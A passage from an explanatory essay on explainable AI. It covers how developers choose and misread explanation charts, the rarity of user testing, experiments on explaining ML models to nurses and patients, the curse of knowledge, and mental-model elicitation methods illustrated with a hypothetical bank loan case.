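Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The false charts lowered people's confidence in the ML model, but did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. When asked what the score on a chart's axis stood for, at most 5.6 per cent answered accurately for any type of chart, and roughly half did not understand it at all.

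Many written answers were stories that made the charts seem plausible. One person with genuine charts thought the ML model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit. Another, who had false charts, said they made "actual sense". Almost everyone has some idea of why people earn what they earn, so income is an easy subject for such stories, and lending may be too.

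Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the ML model, although the jump in the late thirties worried one participant with only two months' experience. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. The survey may exaggerate the problem, because participants could not explore the data themselves and would never be held responsible for the ML model.

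Developers use explanations to check whether an ML model works in a reasonable way, but judging explanations by how sensible they look can defeat that check. If two tools disagree and the developer keeps the one that matches her beliefs, the model will pass the check regardless of how it works. The bank's data scientist believes that uneven income is risky, so she stops looking when she sees it at the top of the SHAP chart. Someone who thought seasonal income was harmless would have been surprised by the same chart and might have checked the old loans.

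### Framing or habit?

These studies show that data scientists often choose tools by reputation, convenience and the type of data, and that some choose by their own sense of what should matter. They do not show that a different framing of the problem would have led to a different choice of tool. Testing that would require giving similar developers the same data but different accounts of the problem. Krishna and colleagues did not do this, nor did Kaur and colleagues, who assigned the tools at random.

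Habit could also explain a developer's choice of method. A developer who uses SHAP for every table of data will use it whether the bank asks who is likely to default or what refused applicants could change. Her view of the problem then has little influence on her choice of tool, though it probably has more on her choice of target and features, and on when she stops checking. The best evidence that beliefs about the subject affect the choice of explanation is that 32 per cent of the reasons people gave for their choices appealed to intuition. But those people were choosing between finished explanations, for a criminal justice dataset that Krishna and colleagues had picked for its simplicity.

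### Do researchers build explanations for themselves?

Developers can only use the tools they have, and many of these come from research. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that most researchers in the field build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They took the idea from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which Alan Cooper blames bad software on programmers who design for people like themselves.

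Their remedy was to start from what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation. They considered the most important finding to be that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. "Because he was hot" explains why Mr Jones opened the window, but not why he did so instead of turning on the air conditioner. Similarly, the caterer may want to know why the bank refused her but approved the bakery next door, and a list of the features that set her apart from the average borrower does not answer that.

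As evidence, Miller and colleagues reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, four included tests of their explanations using data from people, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Miller and colleagues called their survey light and far from comprehensive, but wrote that the results reflected many other papers they had read.

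Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read these 253 and found that 128 had tested their method on people, 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

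The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms did not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The total also includes any paper with the right words in its title or abstract, whether or not it proposed a new way of explaining anything. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested with users. The two figures are far apart, but in both cases only a minority of papers tested with users. However, Suh and colleagues wrongly report that none of the papers in Miller and colleagues' scan had done so.

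Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some used two or three experts, or used students instead of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Often the test was little more than asking people whether they found the method explainable.

Researchers could have end-users in mind and still never test their methods on them, so a shortage of tests does not prove that researchers build for themselves. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) reviewed 64 papers in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* and report that technical people build the explanation methods and concentrate on computational problems. But one of the papers they cite for this is by Miller, so this finding is not independent support. Experiments in which developers design explanations for end-users, such as *Policy alone is probably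 not the solution* (2025), address the claim more directly.

Another test is whether researchers favour the same explanations as the people who receive them. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had people choose between explanations of advertisements and loan decisions. Counterfactuals are popular with researchers, but people generally liked them less than lists of important features, except after bad news such as a refused loan. Researchers' preferences are therefore a poor guide in general, but they suit the caterer, whose bank shows her a feature instead of a counterfactual. The study measured preferences, and an explanation that people like may still not help them.

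Defenders of the field reasonably reply that many methods are tools for developers and researchers and don't need to make sense to lay readers. A developer can use an attribution to find a fault in the data even if no customer could understand the attribution. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no side in the debate over the value of such explanations, but treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking an ML model. The critics accept part of this reply. Miller and colleagues write that not every paper needs an experiment on people. Suh and colleagues exempt work that uses explanations for scientific discovery or to study how a system works, because experts can check those results directly. They believe such work is a small minority, but did not count it.

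The reply shifts the question to whether developers can use these tools. In Kaur and colleagues' study, most participants could not say what the charts measured, even though they were the intended readers. The reply also covers only developers' own use of a method. SHAP might have helped the bank's data scientist discover that her ML model was treating seasonal trades as unstable ones. The representative has a different task, but the bank gave him the top line of her chart.

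## How well do developers judge what other people need from an explanation?

The data scientist put "uneven monthly income" on the representative's screen because the phrase made sense to her. To help him, she needed to judge what he already knew, what he wanted to do for the caterer, and what she could leave out. Miller and colleagues suspected that technical people are bad at this. Two large experiments have since tested how well developers explain an ML model to outsiders when assigned to do so.

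### Explaining an eye test to nurses and patients

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* describes experiments that Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues ran as homework in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. They analysed the work of the 194 students who agreed to take part. About 63 per cent of the class had data science experience from a job, an internship or research, and 29 per cent had worked in industry.

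The students had to explain a fictional low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would use the device at mobile clinics and in patients' homes. Its ML model uses the patient's age, gender and a photograph of the eye to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The students received a trained ML model and its data, and wrote a web handbook on how the device works in general and a web handout on one patient's result, each made up of several pages. They had already taken about four hours of classes on explanation, mostly on tools such as LIME. The task took about eight hours.

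Each student also received a policy to follow. In the first experiment, with 124 students, the policy was only guidance, and students assessed their own compliance. The researchers randomly assigned six versions of it. The short version was one sentence from the US government's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain language, a notice that automation is in use, the name of whoever is responsible, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long version added requirements such as describing the device's limitations, listing the personal data behind a decision, telling people how to report harm, and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level. Each length came in three forms, one with the stated purpose of better collaboration between people and AI, one with the stated purpose of respect for people's dignity, and one with no stated purpose.

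These differences had almost no effect. Students tended to report the ML model's accuracy whether or not they were asked to, and rarely named the responsible organisation, although all of them were asked to. Almost all the handouts (98 per cent) had a picture of the eye with regions marked by an explanation tool, often with no explanation for the patient of what the marks meant. About four in five of these pictures came from LIME or Anchors, the two tools covered in the course.

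In the second experiment, 70 students in the next semester all received the long policy. The assignment told them to write the handbook for nurses and the handout for patients, and their grades depended on compliance. Nahar and colleagues then looked for four kinds of failure in the handbooks and handouts from both experiments.

| Failure | Example | How common | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
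| Even an expert could not interpret it | A printed list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels | 7% of handouts, 12% of handbooks | No meaningful change |
| Readers needed to know machine learning | Terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix", or marked regions with no stated meaning | 88% of all solutions | No improvement |
| Patients needed to know medicine | "Microaneurysms", without a definition | 22% of handouts | No significant change |
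| It ignored the reader's situation | No advice on what the patient should do next | 66% of students | Fewer failures, mainly in handbooks |

### What grading changed

Grading made students comply with more of the policy. For example, more of them described the device's limitations. But only 20 per cent listed the personal data behind a decision, and 47 per cent gave a way to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged users to report problems but did not say where.

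Almost everyone failed the requirement for plain language. Only four handouts reached an eighth-grade level, and no student managed it in both documents. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "You have severe diabetic retinopathy" has five words and 13 syllables, so its grade is 1.95 + 30.68 − 15.59, or about 17. The name of the disease alone makes the test hard to pass. A student could also pass by using short words that don't help a patient. The test is so poor a guide to whether patients would understand a handout that the researchers' own reading of the documents is more informative.

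They judged that grading reduced only one of the four failures. Following the rules on harm and limitations made students think about how people would use the device, which improved their handbooks. But the two experiments used different classes, and the second assignment also specified the readers, so grading may not explain all of the improvement.

Students judged their own work poorly. In the first experiment, many claimed to have complied when they obviously had not, though many also admitted they did not know how to write accessibly. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

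A few wrote good handouts. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition in which abnormal new blood vessels grow in the retina, that it could cause blindness, and that the patient should urgently see an eye specialist. Even the better handouts usually contained more than clinicians wanted, such as instructions for reading the marked picture.

### Students without patients, judged by researchers

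The figure of 88 per cent is an informed estimate of how many explanations would have failed their readers, because no nurse or patient read them. The researchers had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and had attended diabetes conferences over two years. Two raters agreed closely when they both checked a sample of 40 explanations for the four failures, but this only shows that they applied the same standard. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more critical than the average user. Some nurses may well know what a confusion matrix is, since it only counts right and wrong results for each grade of disease.

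The students also worked without the clinicians, patients and designers whom a product team could consult, so the experiments can't show how much better a team with domain experts would have done. But the students had just taken classes on explanation, which gave them an advantage over many working developers.

### The curse of knowledge

The "curse of knowledge" that some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees mentioned is a term from economics. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) credit the term to Robin Hogarth and use it to mean that better-informed people can't ignore what they know when they predict the judgments of people who know less.

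In their experiment, 51 business students read investment reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual figure, because the first group had not seen it. Instead, their guesses moved towards it. Camerer and colleagues measured the bias with a weight, *w*:

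guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's average prediction)

A person with *w* = 0 has no bias, while a person with *w* = 1 assumes that everybody knows the answer. If the first group predicted $3.00 a share on average, the company earned $4.00, and somebody guesses that the first group predicted $3.40, then *w* is 0.4.

One of the reports suggests how this could happen. It mentioned that a takeover had reduced a chemical company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. A reader who knows about the rise sees the remark about the takeover as an obvious clue and can easily assume that everyone else noticed it too.

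The bias persisted among 32 students who earned a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the first group's actual prediction after each guess, but did no better than the rest. Students who traded assets that paid out according to the first group's predictions had about half as much bias. People also seem not to notice the problem. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* that people valued extra information for predicting how uninformed people would perform, even when having it reduced their own earnings.

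In *The curse of expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) found a similar bias: experts underestimated how long beginners would take to complete a task. According to the blog of OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, she tried to correct this by asking experts to recall learning the skill themselves and by giving them a list of difficulties that beginners commonly face. Neither method made their predictions more accurate.

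*The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) concludes that learning makes people worse at judging what others know because they lack good clues about it. This would explain the failures above better than experts simply forgetting to put themselves in a beginner's place. People in the study estimated how many beginners would know certain facts. After studying the facts themselves, they relied less on their own experience, which was by then a worse guide to what beginners knew. Making them rely on it even less did not improve their estimates. On this account, developers need information about their users, which they cannot get by trying harder to imagine being one of them.

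The curse of knowledge could affect the retinopathy students even though they were not medical experts. In the earnings experiment, the harmful knowledge was only a single number that people had just read. Similarly, a student who looked up "microaneurysm" in the morning may have found it an ordinary word by the evening, though nobody measured this. The laboratory studies asked people to predict numbers, such as earnings or times, while a developer has to decide what to put in an explanation.

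### Explaining to someone who can answer

People explaining something face to face constantly get clues about what the listener knows or wants to know. In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) studied how people use these clues. They had nine students each explain the board game Quarto to another person, without the game in front of them. They interviewed the explainers before and after, and replayed short scenes from a video of the explanation, asking what the listener had known or wanted to know at each point.

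The researchers sorted the answers into those about how the game is built, such as its pieces, rules and goal, and those about its point, such as strategy and why people enjoy it. Before meeting their listeners, the explainers relied mostly on their own knowledge and on what people generally know about games. They expected the listener to care more about the point of a game (107 remarks) than about how it is built (58). Midway through the explanations, the questions and comments they had noticed were mostly about pieces and rules (50 remarks, against 18 about the point of the game). By then, the explainers had firm beliefs about what the listener had and had not understood, and they increasingly based these beliefs on what the listener said.

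Even so, they often stopped explaining while they believed the listener still had gaps in their understanding. They thought some gaps didn't matter and others would close only once the listener played the game.

Schaffer and colleagues recorded what the explainers believed, so their results do not show whether the beliefs were right. With only nine explainers and a simple game, the study is also weak evidence about software. But it shows that a developer who writes a handbook alone lacks a listener whose questions could correct her assumptions. The retinopathy students had to keep their initial assumptions because no patient could interrupt to ask what a marked region meant.

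### Two groups watch the same robots

Developers can test an explanation on themselves or a colleague, but this works only if the eventual users will read it the same way. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported hints from a case study that people who have technical knowledge of computing perceive explanations differently from those who don't. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) then compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming.

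Both groups watched videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The same program controlled all three, so they made identical moves. It scores each possible move by its expected future reward, then picks the move with the highest score. The robots differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in everyday language, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed the scores for the possible moves, without labels.

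Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, but the groups differed over the other two. The AI students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. People without an AI background preferred the announcements to the numbers on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three robots.

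Written comments suggest why. Many AI students expected to be able to use the numbers to debug the robot, although only a small minority worked out what they were. The numbers show which move the program rates highest, but not why. Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". They liked the announcements because they could check that the robot did what it said it would, a use the researchers had not intended.

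The participants only watched and ranked, so the study shows which explanations they preferred, not which would have helped them. Ehsan and colleagues used a translation program to produce the winning robot's reasons, which were plausible ones that a person might give rather than a record of how the robot chose its moves. The two groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since the researchers could not randomly assign people's backgrounds.

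Technical training made unlabelled numbers look useful, so a data scientist who shows a SHAP chart to another data scientist may get approval that is little guide to how the representative would respond. Ehsan and colleagues also cite fieldwork in which data scientists and business analysts read the same accuracy score differently. The analysts used it to judge the whole system, while the data scientists used it to see what kinds of error the system made.

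They suggest telling users when a system is being used outside the conditions it was built for. In their example, a lending officer in South Asia who knows that the system was trained on North American data might overrule its refusal of a wealthy farmer with an unusual kind of income. The bank's data scientist could likewise share that her training data contained few caterers. No chart shows this, and it would probably help the representative more than the chart does.

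### Knowledge, skill or incentive?

Most of the failures remained in the second retinopathy experiment even though students were graded, and money did not remove the bias in the earnings experiment either. Rewarding developers for explaining well, through grades at a university or through regulation and reviews at a company, may therefore not be enough. But the grades rewarded compliance with a policy, not whether a real patient understood the handout. At a company, a reward for patients' understanding might lead a developer to visit a clinic and ask, which students had no chance to do for their homework.

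The students mostly blamed their writing. Courses, editors and software that simplifies text would help with this and probably remove much of the jargon, but the content would stay the same. Some students did put technical ideas into everyday words, yet they wrote long descriptions of surrogate models, the simple models that tools such as LIME fit to a black box. An editor could have shortened those passages, but only somebody who knew what patients want would have removed them entirely.

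Lack of knowledge about users explains more of the failures. Nahar and colleagues noticed that the students hardly ever mentioned how hard it is to know what a nurse or patient would want explained. The researchers recommend interviewing users and borrowing a practice from medical schools, where actors play patients so that students can rehearse explaining a diagnosis. They also suggest that developers question a language model playing a patient. This is inexpensive, but the model's answers need checking against real patients, and the researchers found language models unreliable for part of their own analysis. Working near users is not enough either, since the Norwegian developers in Sporsem and colleagues' study could have asked their clinicians what they wanted but did not.

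Ignorance can't explain everything, though. The students had presumably all been patients and knew that a patient with bad news wants to hear what happens next, but most of them did not use this knowledge. A prompt may be enough to correct failures of this kind, since neglect of the reader's situation was the failure that shrank under grading, and the graded policy included questions about harm and misuse. Adding the question "What can the customer do now?" to the bank's review form would take almost no effort. It might make the data scientist realise that her screen has no answer, but she would still have to ask the representative which answers he could use.

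## How do teams find out what end-users believe?

Besides asking which answers the representative could use, the data scientist needs to know what the representative already believes about borrowers and the system. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), who work on informing the public about risks, argue that nobody can know what information people need without talking to them. They add in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and that this error grows as their backgrounds diverge.

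Psychologists call drawing out a person's beliefs "elicitation". In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) list eleven ways to do it. They accept that people can't report everything they understand and may report it badly, but think people can explain a good deal if a task gives them some structure.

### Getting people to talk

In an open interview, the data scientist would ask the representative something broad, such as what makes a small business fall behind on a loan, and let him choose what to bring up. He may mention things nobody at head office has thought of. But the result depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. If she asks whether he knows that the system looks at swings in monthly income, she has told him that it does. He may also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention.

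In a think-aloud session, the representative works through a few real applications and says what he is thinking, as Norman's calculator users did. This shows which beliefs he uses during the task, which may not be the ones he would give in an interview. However, transcribing and analysing the recordings takes a lot of time, and people don't put some judgments into words. For example, a transcript would have captured almost nothing of how the Norwegian clinicians settled a disagreement by replaying a clip and pointing.

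The team can also go back over the task with the user after it is finished, perhaps using a video. Hoffman and colleagues suggest prepared questions for this, including whether the user can imagine circumstances in which the software would give a wrong answer.

In self-explanation, or "teach-back", end-users explain the system in their own words, as if to a new colleague. People often think they understand a complicated system until they have to explain it and notice the gaps. Noticing these gaps is useful in training, but it makes self-explanation awkward as a measurement, because the person may understand the system better afterwards.

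### Cards, drawings and predictions

In card sorting, the team writes concepts on cards and asks the person to group the ones that belong together. The representative might put "savings" next to "uneven income". The team learns that he connects the two, but not whether he thinks savings make up for uneven income or that people with uneven incomes can't save. Sorting by similarity reveals little of what people believe about events and processes.

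A drawing or concept map can show any kind of relation, because the end-user labels the lines between concepts. For example, an end-user could draw an arrow from "savings" to "missed payments" and label it "prevents". Maps take longer than cards, but Hoffman and colleagues consider them a rich and thorough record of a mental model.

A prediction task is quicker. The representative sees past applications without the decisions and says which ones the system approved. His score alone can be misleading. If the bank approves 80 per cent of applicants, he can get 80 per cent right by always answering "approved". He can also be right for the wrong reason, for example by predicting a refusal because of a missed payment when the main cause was uneven income. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and somebody then has to analyse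 the reasons.

In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) also object to relying on the number of correct predictions, since it does not show which belief caused the errors. They distinguish three kinds of mismatch between a person's mental model and the system: the person doesn't know about something that matters, includes something that doesn't matter, or connects the right things in the wrong way. Collecting the concepts a person uses can reveal the first two. To find every wrong connection, a researcher also needs to know the direction of each relation, meaning whether A affects B or B affects A.

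They propose a task that would cover all three. Participants look at patient profiles and the diagnoses of a mock AI system, whose rules the researcher has written. They then reconstruct each rule by choosing from lists when it applies (say, blood glucose above a certain level), what else has to be true (say, the patient is tired), and whether this makes a diagnosis of diabetes more or less likely. The researcher counts the correct elements, missing elements and correct relations.

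Schrills and Franke did not try the task on anyone, so they have no evidence that it works. The scoring would be objective because the rules are known, but a black box has no such list of rules to score against. A fixed list of choices also prevents people from expressing a belief the researcher hasn't thought of.

In three other methods from the review, people respond to explanations they are given. A person can pick the explanation closest to their own view, look for mistakes the researcher has planted in one, or list an explanation's strengths and weaknesses and then see an expert's list. In the last method, called ShadowBox, end-users compare their own mental model with the expert's, whereas the developers Hong and colleagues interviewed did most of the comparing themselves.

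### Why teams need more than one method

These methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people with adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In another, from 1984, people ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. The representative may be in a similar position, knowing that asking for less money can help but not why.

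Hoffman and colleagues recommend using at least two methods. If people with good mental models also perform well, later studies can measure only performance, which takes less work. But a team has to establish this link for its own system first.

*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) proposes that designers go to the workplace and combine observation, interviews, card sorting and thinking aloud. They would study how people do the work and what shapes it, such as quality standards, the division of tasks, equipment and hierarchy. At the bank, this might reveal that the representative has five minutes per customer, or that he needs his manager's permission to suggest a smaller loan. He might not mention either in an interview about what he believes. The paper illustrates the proposal with an unfinished project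 in aircraft maintenance. Cabour and colleagues found only a few earlier papers that connected such fieldwork to the design of explanations.

### The mental models approach

Risk communication researchers developed a full procedure for comparing what experts and the public believe. One of its first subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* reports that experts in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

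Bostrom, Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan published their study of radon in 1992. With Cynthia Atman, they later wrote a handbook on the method, *Risk Communication* (2001). Its principle, according to Morgan and colleagues, is that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but don't know yet, which they say risk messages often fail to do. The procedure has five steps:

1. Experts describe the risk in an influence diagram, a network of factors joined by arrows that show what affects what. One for radon might lead from gas in the soil, through cracks in the foundations, to the air in the house and the risk of cancer. It would also include choices such as testing the air or sealing the cracks.
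2. Researchers hold open interviews with members of the public and code each statement against the diagram. They note which parts people mention, which parts they leave out and which beliefs have no place in it.
3. A survey with fixed questions measures how common each belief is among the people who will receive the message.
4. The researchers write a message that fills the important gaps and corrects the important errors.
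5. They test the message on readers and revise it.

The interviews in the second step find beliefs that a questionnaire would miss because its writers had not thought of them. The handbook's chapter *Mental Models Interviews* calls these interviews critical for learning what people already know. Bostrom writes that when laypeople misunderstand a risk, they have usually missed a detail or given too much weight to something minor. For example, some people think that most exposure to radon comes from mining or industrial waste, when for most people it comes from the soil under the house. Such mistakes can lead people to support measures that don't help. A message that tells people how serious a risk is but not what they can do about it can make them more anxious.

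The team then used the approach to write and test brochures. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) applied it to the brochures' content, structure and organisation. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three radon brochures using thinking aloud, problem solving and a true-false test. Readers could also answer "maybe true", "maybe false" or "don't know" on the test, so the researchers could tell a firm false belief from a guess.

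### Has the approach worked?

Most researchers who use the mental models approach stop before they have a message to test. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies found in early 2014, identified more than 100 papers that applied it. Researchers wrote and evaluated a message in only 12 of them, and only eight of those compared the message with a control. Five assigned people to the messages at random.

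All 12 studies reported some benefit, usually better knowledge of the subject. But the researchers generally wrote both the message and the questions, so their readers had an advantage if the competing message did not cover the same points. Only four studies tested the message specifically on its intended audience. The reviewers also note that few studies explained how the competing message was developed, which makes it hard to say whether a quicker procedure would have done as well.

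Three studies also measured attitudes, but only one measured behavior. In that study, young women who watched a video about sexually transmitted diseases did not learn significantly more than women who received a book or a brochure. Yet after six months, women in the control groups were twice as likely to have a diagnosed infection. The book contained the same information as the video, so the format may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that a knowledge test can miss a more important effect.

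### Scoring the representative

The bank could use the same steps to prepare a guide to loan refusals for its 80 branch representatives. The numbers here are invented.

The data scientist first draws a diagram, with ten arrows, of what leads to three missed payments. The sum requested affects the monthly instalment, the instalment affects how often the owner runs short of cash, and running short leads to missed payments. Savings, uneven income and other debts also affect how often the owner runs short. A short trading record and falling sales make the business more likely to close, and closure leads to missed payments. The last arrow runs from the owner's past payment record to missed payments.

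A colleague then interviews the representative and, after removing repetitions, finds seven separate statements about why borrowers default.

| What the representative said | Matching arrow in the diagram |
|---|---|
| A bigger loan means bigger instalments. | Sum requested to instalment |
| Big instalments leave an owner short of cash. | Instalment to cash shortage |
| Owners miss payments when the cash runs out. | Cash shortage to missed payments |
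| Savings get an owner through a bad month. | Savings to cash shortage |
| People who have always paid keep paying. | Past record to missed payments |
| Owners who phone the branch before missing a payment nearly always catch up. | None |
| Family firms don't default. | None |

His coverage is the share of the diagram's arrows that he mentioned:

coverage = 5 / 10 = 50 per cent

He also has two beliefs that are not in the diagram. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar score for explanations of AI systems. They break an expert's explanation into concepts, relations and complete statements, and calculate what percentage of each appears in the user's explanation. For example, they break an expert's three-sentence account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements.

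The coverage figure is less exact than it looks. The representative said that "people who have always paid keep paying", and a coder has to decide whether this matches the last arrow. He thinks a clean record is enough, while the data scientist treats it as one factor among several. A stricter coder would reject the match and give him 40 per cent. He surely also knows that closed businesses miss payments, but he didn't mention it.

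The survey deals with some of this by having all 80 representatives respond to the same statements. Suppose 72 agree that bigger loans are riskier. The guide can then leave that out. Suppose also that only 16 agree that uneven income makes missed payments more likely, 48 believe that family firms don't default, and 60 believe that owners who phone first catch up. The data scientist would probably explain uneven income in the guide and correct the belief about family firms. She also has to decide what to do about the phone calls.

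### When the expert's diagram is the yardstick

Suppose the bank checks its records and finds that family firms default as often as other firms, but that 36 of 40 owners who phoned before missing a payment eventually caught up. The representative was wrong about family firms and right about owners who phone ahead. Both beliefs still have the same code because neither is in the diagram.

More research on borrowers might not lead the data scientist to add the phone calls, because she counts anyone who misses three payments as having defaulted, even if they catch up later. The analyst might instead draw a diagram of what affects whether the bank gets its money back, with eight arrows, including one from early contact with the branch to repayment. If the representative's statements match six of the eight, his coverage rises by half, to 75 per cent, even though his beliefs haven't changed. Only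 his belief about family firms is outside the diagram.

Critics of the risk researchers raised this problem early. In *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, Johnson (1993) names the radon study among those that start from experts' knowledge and compare the public's knowledge with it. He objects that researchers too often treat knowledge as a single scale with experts at the top. Farmers who know how much conditions vary across their land, or patients who know how differently people react to a drug, may have good reasons to doubt an expert's general statement. Johnson argues that treating their doubts as errors misunderstands how far facts depend on circumstances.

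The approach's creators knew of some of these difficulties. Bostrom writes that misconceptions and disagreements are sometimes hard to tell apart, and that experts also disagree among themselves, partly because they make different value judgments about which harms to count. *Risk Communication* acknowledges that the experts researchers consult may help define the decision the message is about, and that decision then guides the expert diagram.

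But extra beliefs are often wrong. Bostrom's example is people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. Very strong fields do cause physical sensations, but people are extremely unlikely to encounter them in daily life, so this belief is a mistake rather than a disagreement about circumstances. Experts also often predict risks much more reliably than other people because they know more about causes and frequencies.

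How much this weakness matters depends on what the diagram describes. Experts can establish that radon comes out of the soil without asking householders. If the bank's diagram described the system, the data scientist could also defend using it as a standard, because anyone with access to the ML model can check whether it has a feature for the applicant's trade. A diagram of why borrowers default can't be checked this way. The data scientist and the analyst disagree about why borrowers default, so a team that codes the representative's beliefs against the data scientist's diagram assumes the data scientist is right before anyone has looked at the evidence.

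A team can reduce the problem by having someone who has not seen the diagram group the users' statements in the users' own words before the team compares the groups with the diagram. This requires a second round of coding, but it gives a belief such as the one about phone calls its own category before anyone can dismiss it. The team can also divide the beliefs missing from the diagram into those that the evidence contradicts, those that it supports and those that nobody has checked. It should also score the comparison in the other direction by counting how many of the users' supported beliefs the expert left out, which at the bank would show a gap in the data scientist's own mental model.

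### Few users, and beliefs that change

Many teams can reach only a handful of end-users. Hoffman and colleagues think that a representative group of 10 to 12 people is enough for an elicitation task within a larger study. Whether it is enough to discover a belief depends on how common the belief is. If a share *p* of all users would mention it in an interview, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen users does is:

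chance of missing it = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 12 interviews, a team has a 7 per cent chance of missing a belief that one user in five would mention, but a 54 per cent chance of missing one that only one in twenty would. Twelve interviews are also too few to estimate how common a belief is. If three of the 12 users mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. The mental models approach therefore adds a survey, but surveys also need access to users. In one study included in the review of the approach, researchers sent a postal questionnaire about chemical risks to small companies, and only 7 to 12 per cent returned it. The researchers suspected that small firms with thin profit margins spend less on safety and so are less interested in surveys about it.

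Asking users to explain a system can also change what they believe about it. If the representative explains the system to an interviewer on Monday, reads the new guide on Tuesday and explains the system better on Wednesday, the guide may not be the reason, because his own explanation on Monday may have shown him what he didn't understand. The bank could instead interview each representative once, some after reading the guide and others without it, and compare the two groups. But this takes more people, and a team with 12 users may not have enough.

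### A language model that builds a picture of its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a large language model explaining itself should find out what the user believes and adjust, much as a good tutor does during a lesson. In agentic interpretability, as they define it, the language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over several turns of conversation, using a mental model of that person. The person in turn develops a better mental model of the language model. Hoffman and colleagues call a computer's representation of a person a "user model", which avoids confusion with the person's own mental model.

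The user model can be implicit, as when someone mentions that they know nothing about string theory and the language model adjusts its later answers. It can also be explicit, such as a structured record of what the person has understood and what still confuses them. Kim and colleagues argue that without a user model, the system has to guess what the person needs or produce a very long explanation.

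One of their hypothetical examples builds on research in which grandmasters learned new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. A conversational version would work out which ideas a player already understands, set puzzles slightly beyond that level, and answer questions.

Elicitation would happen in every conversation, which would appeal to a team with few researchers. The representative could say he expected an approval because the caterer has never missed a payment, and the system could respond to that belief directly. This goes beyond the proposal, though, because the bank's ML model is not a language model and can't hold a conversation. A language model placed between the representative and the ML model could be wrong about either or both.

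Kim and colleagues think the two mental models cannot be evaluated directly, so they suggest indirect measures. A researcher could test whether the person can predict how the language model will respond to new inputs, or gets better at a task such as chess. These are prediction and performance tests, which have the weaknesses described above. Experiments would also be hard to repeat, because each person's replies shape the rest of the conversation. During development, Kim and colleagues would use other language models as stand-ins for people, which is faster and cheaper. But a simulated representative has only the beliefs that the language model generates, and might never mention the phone calls.

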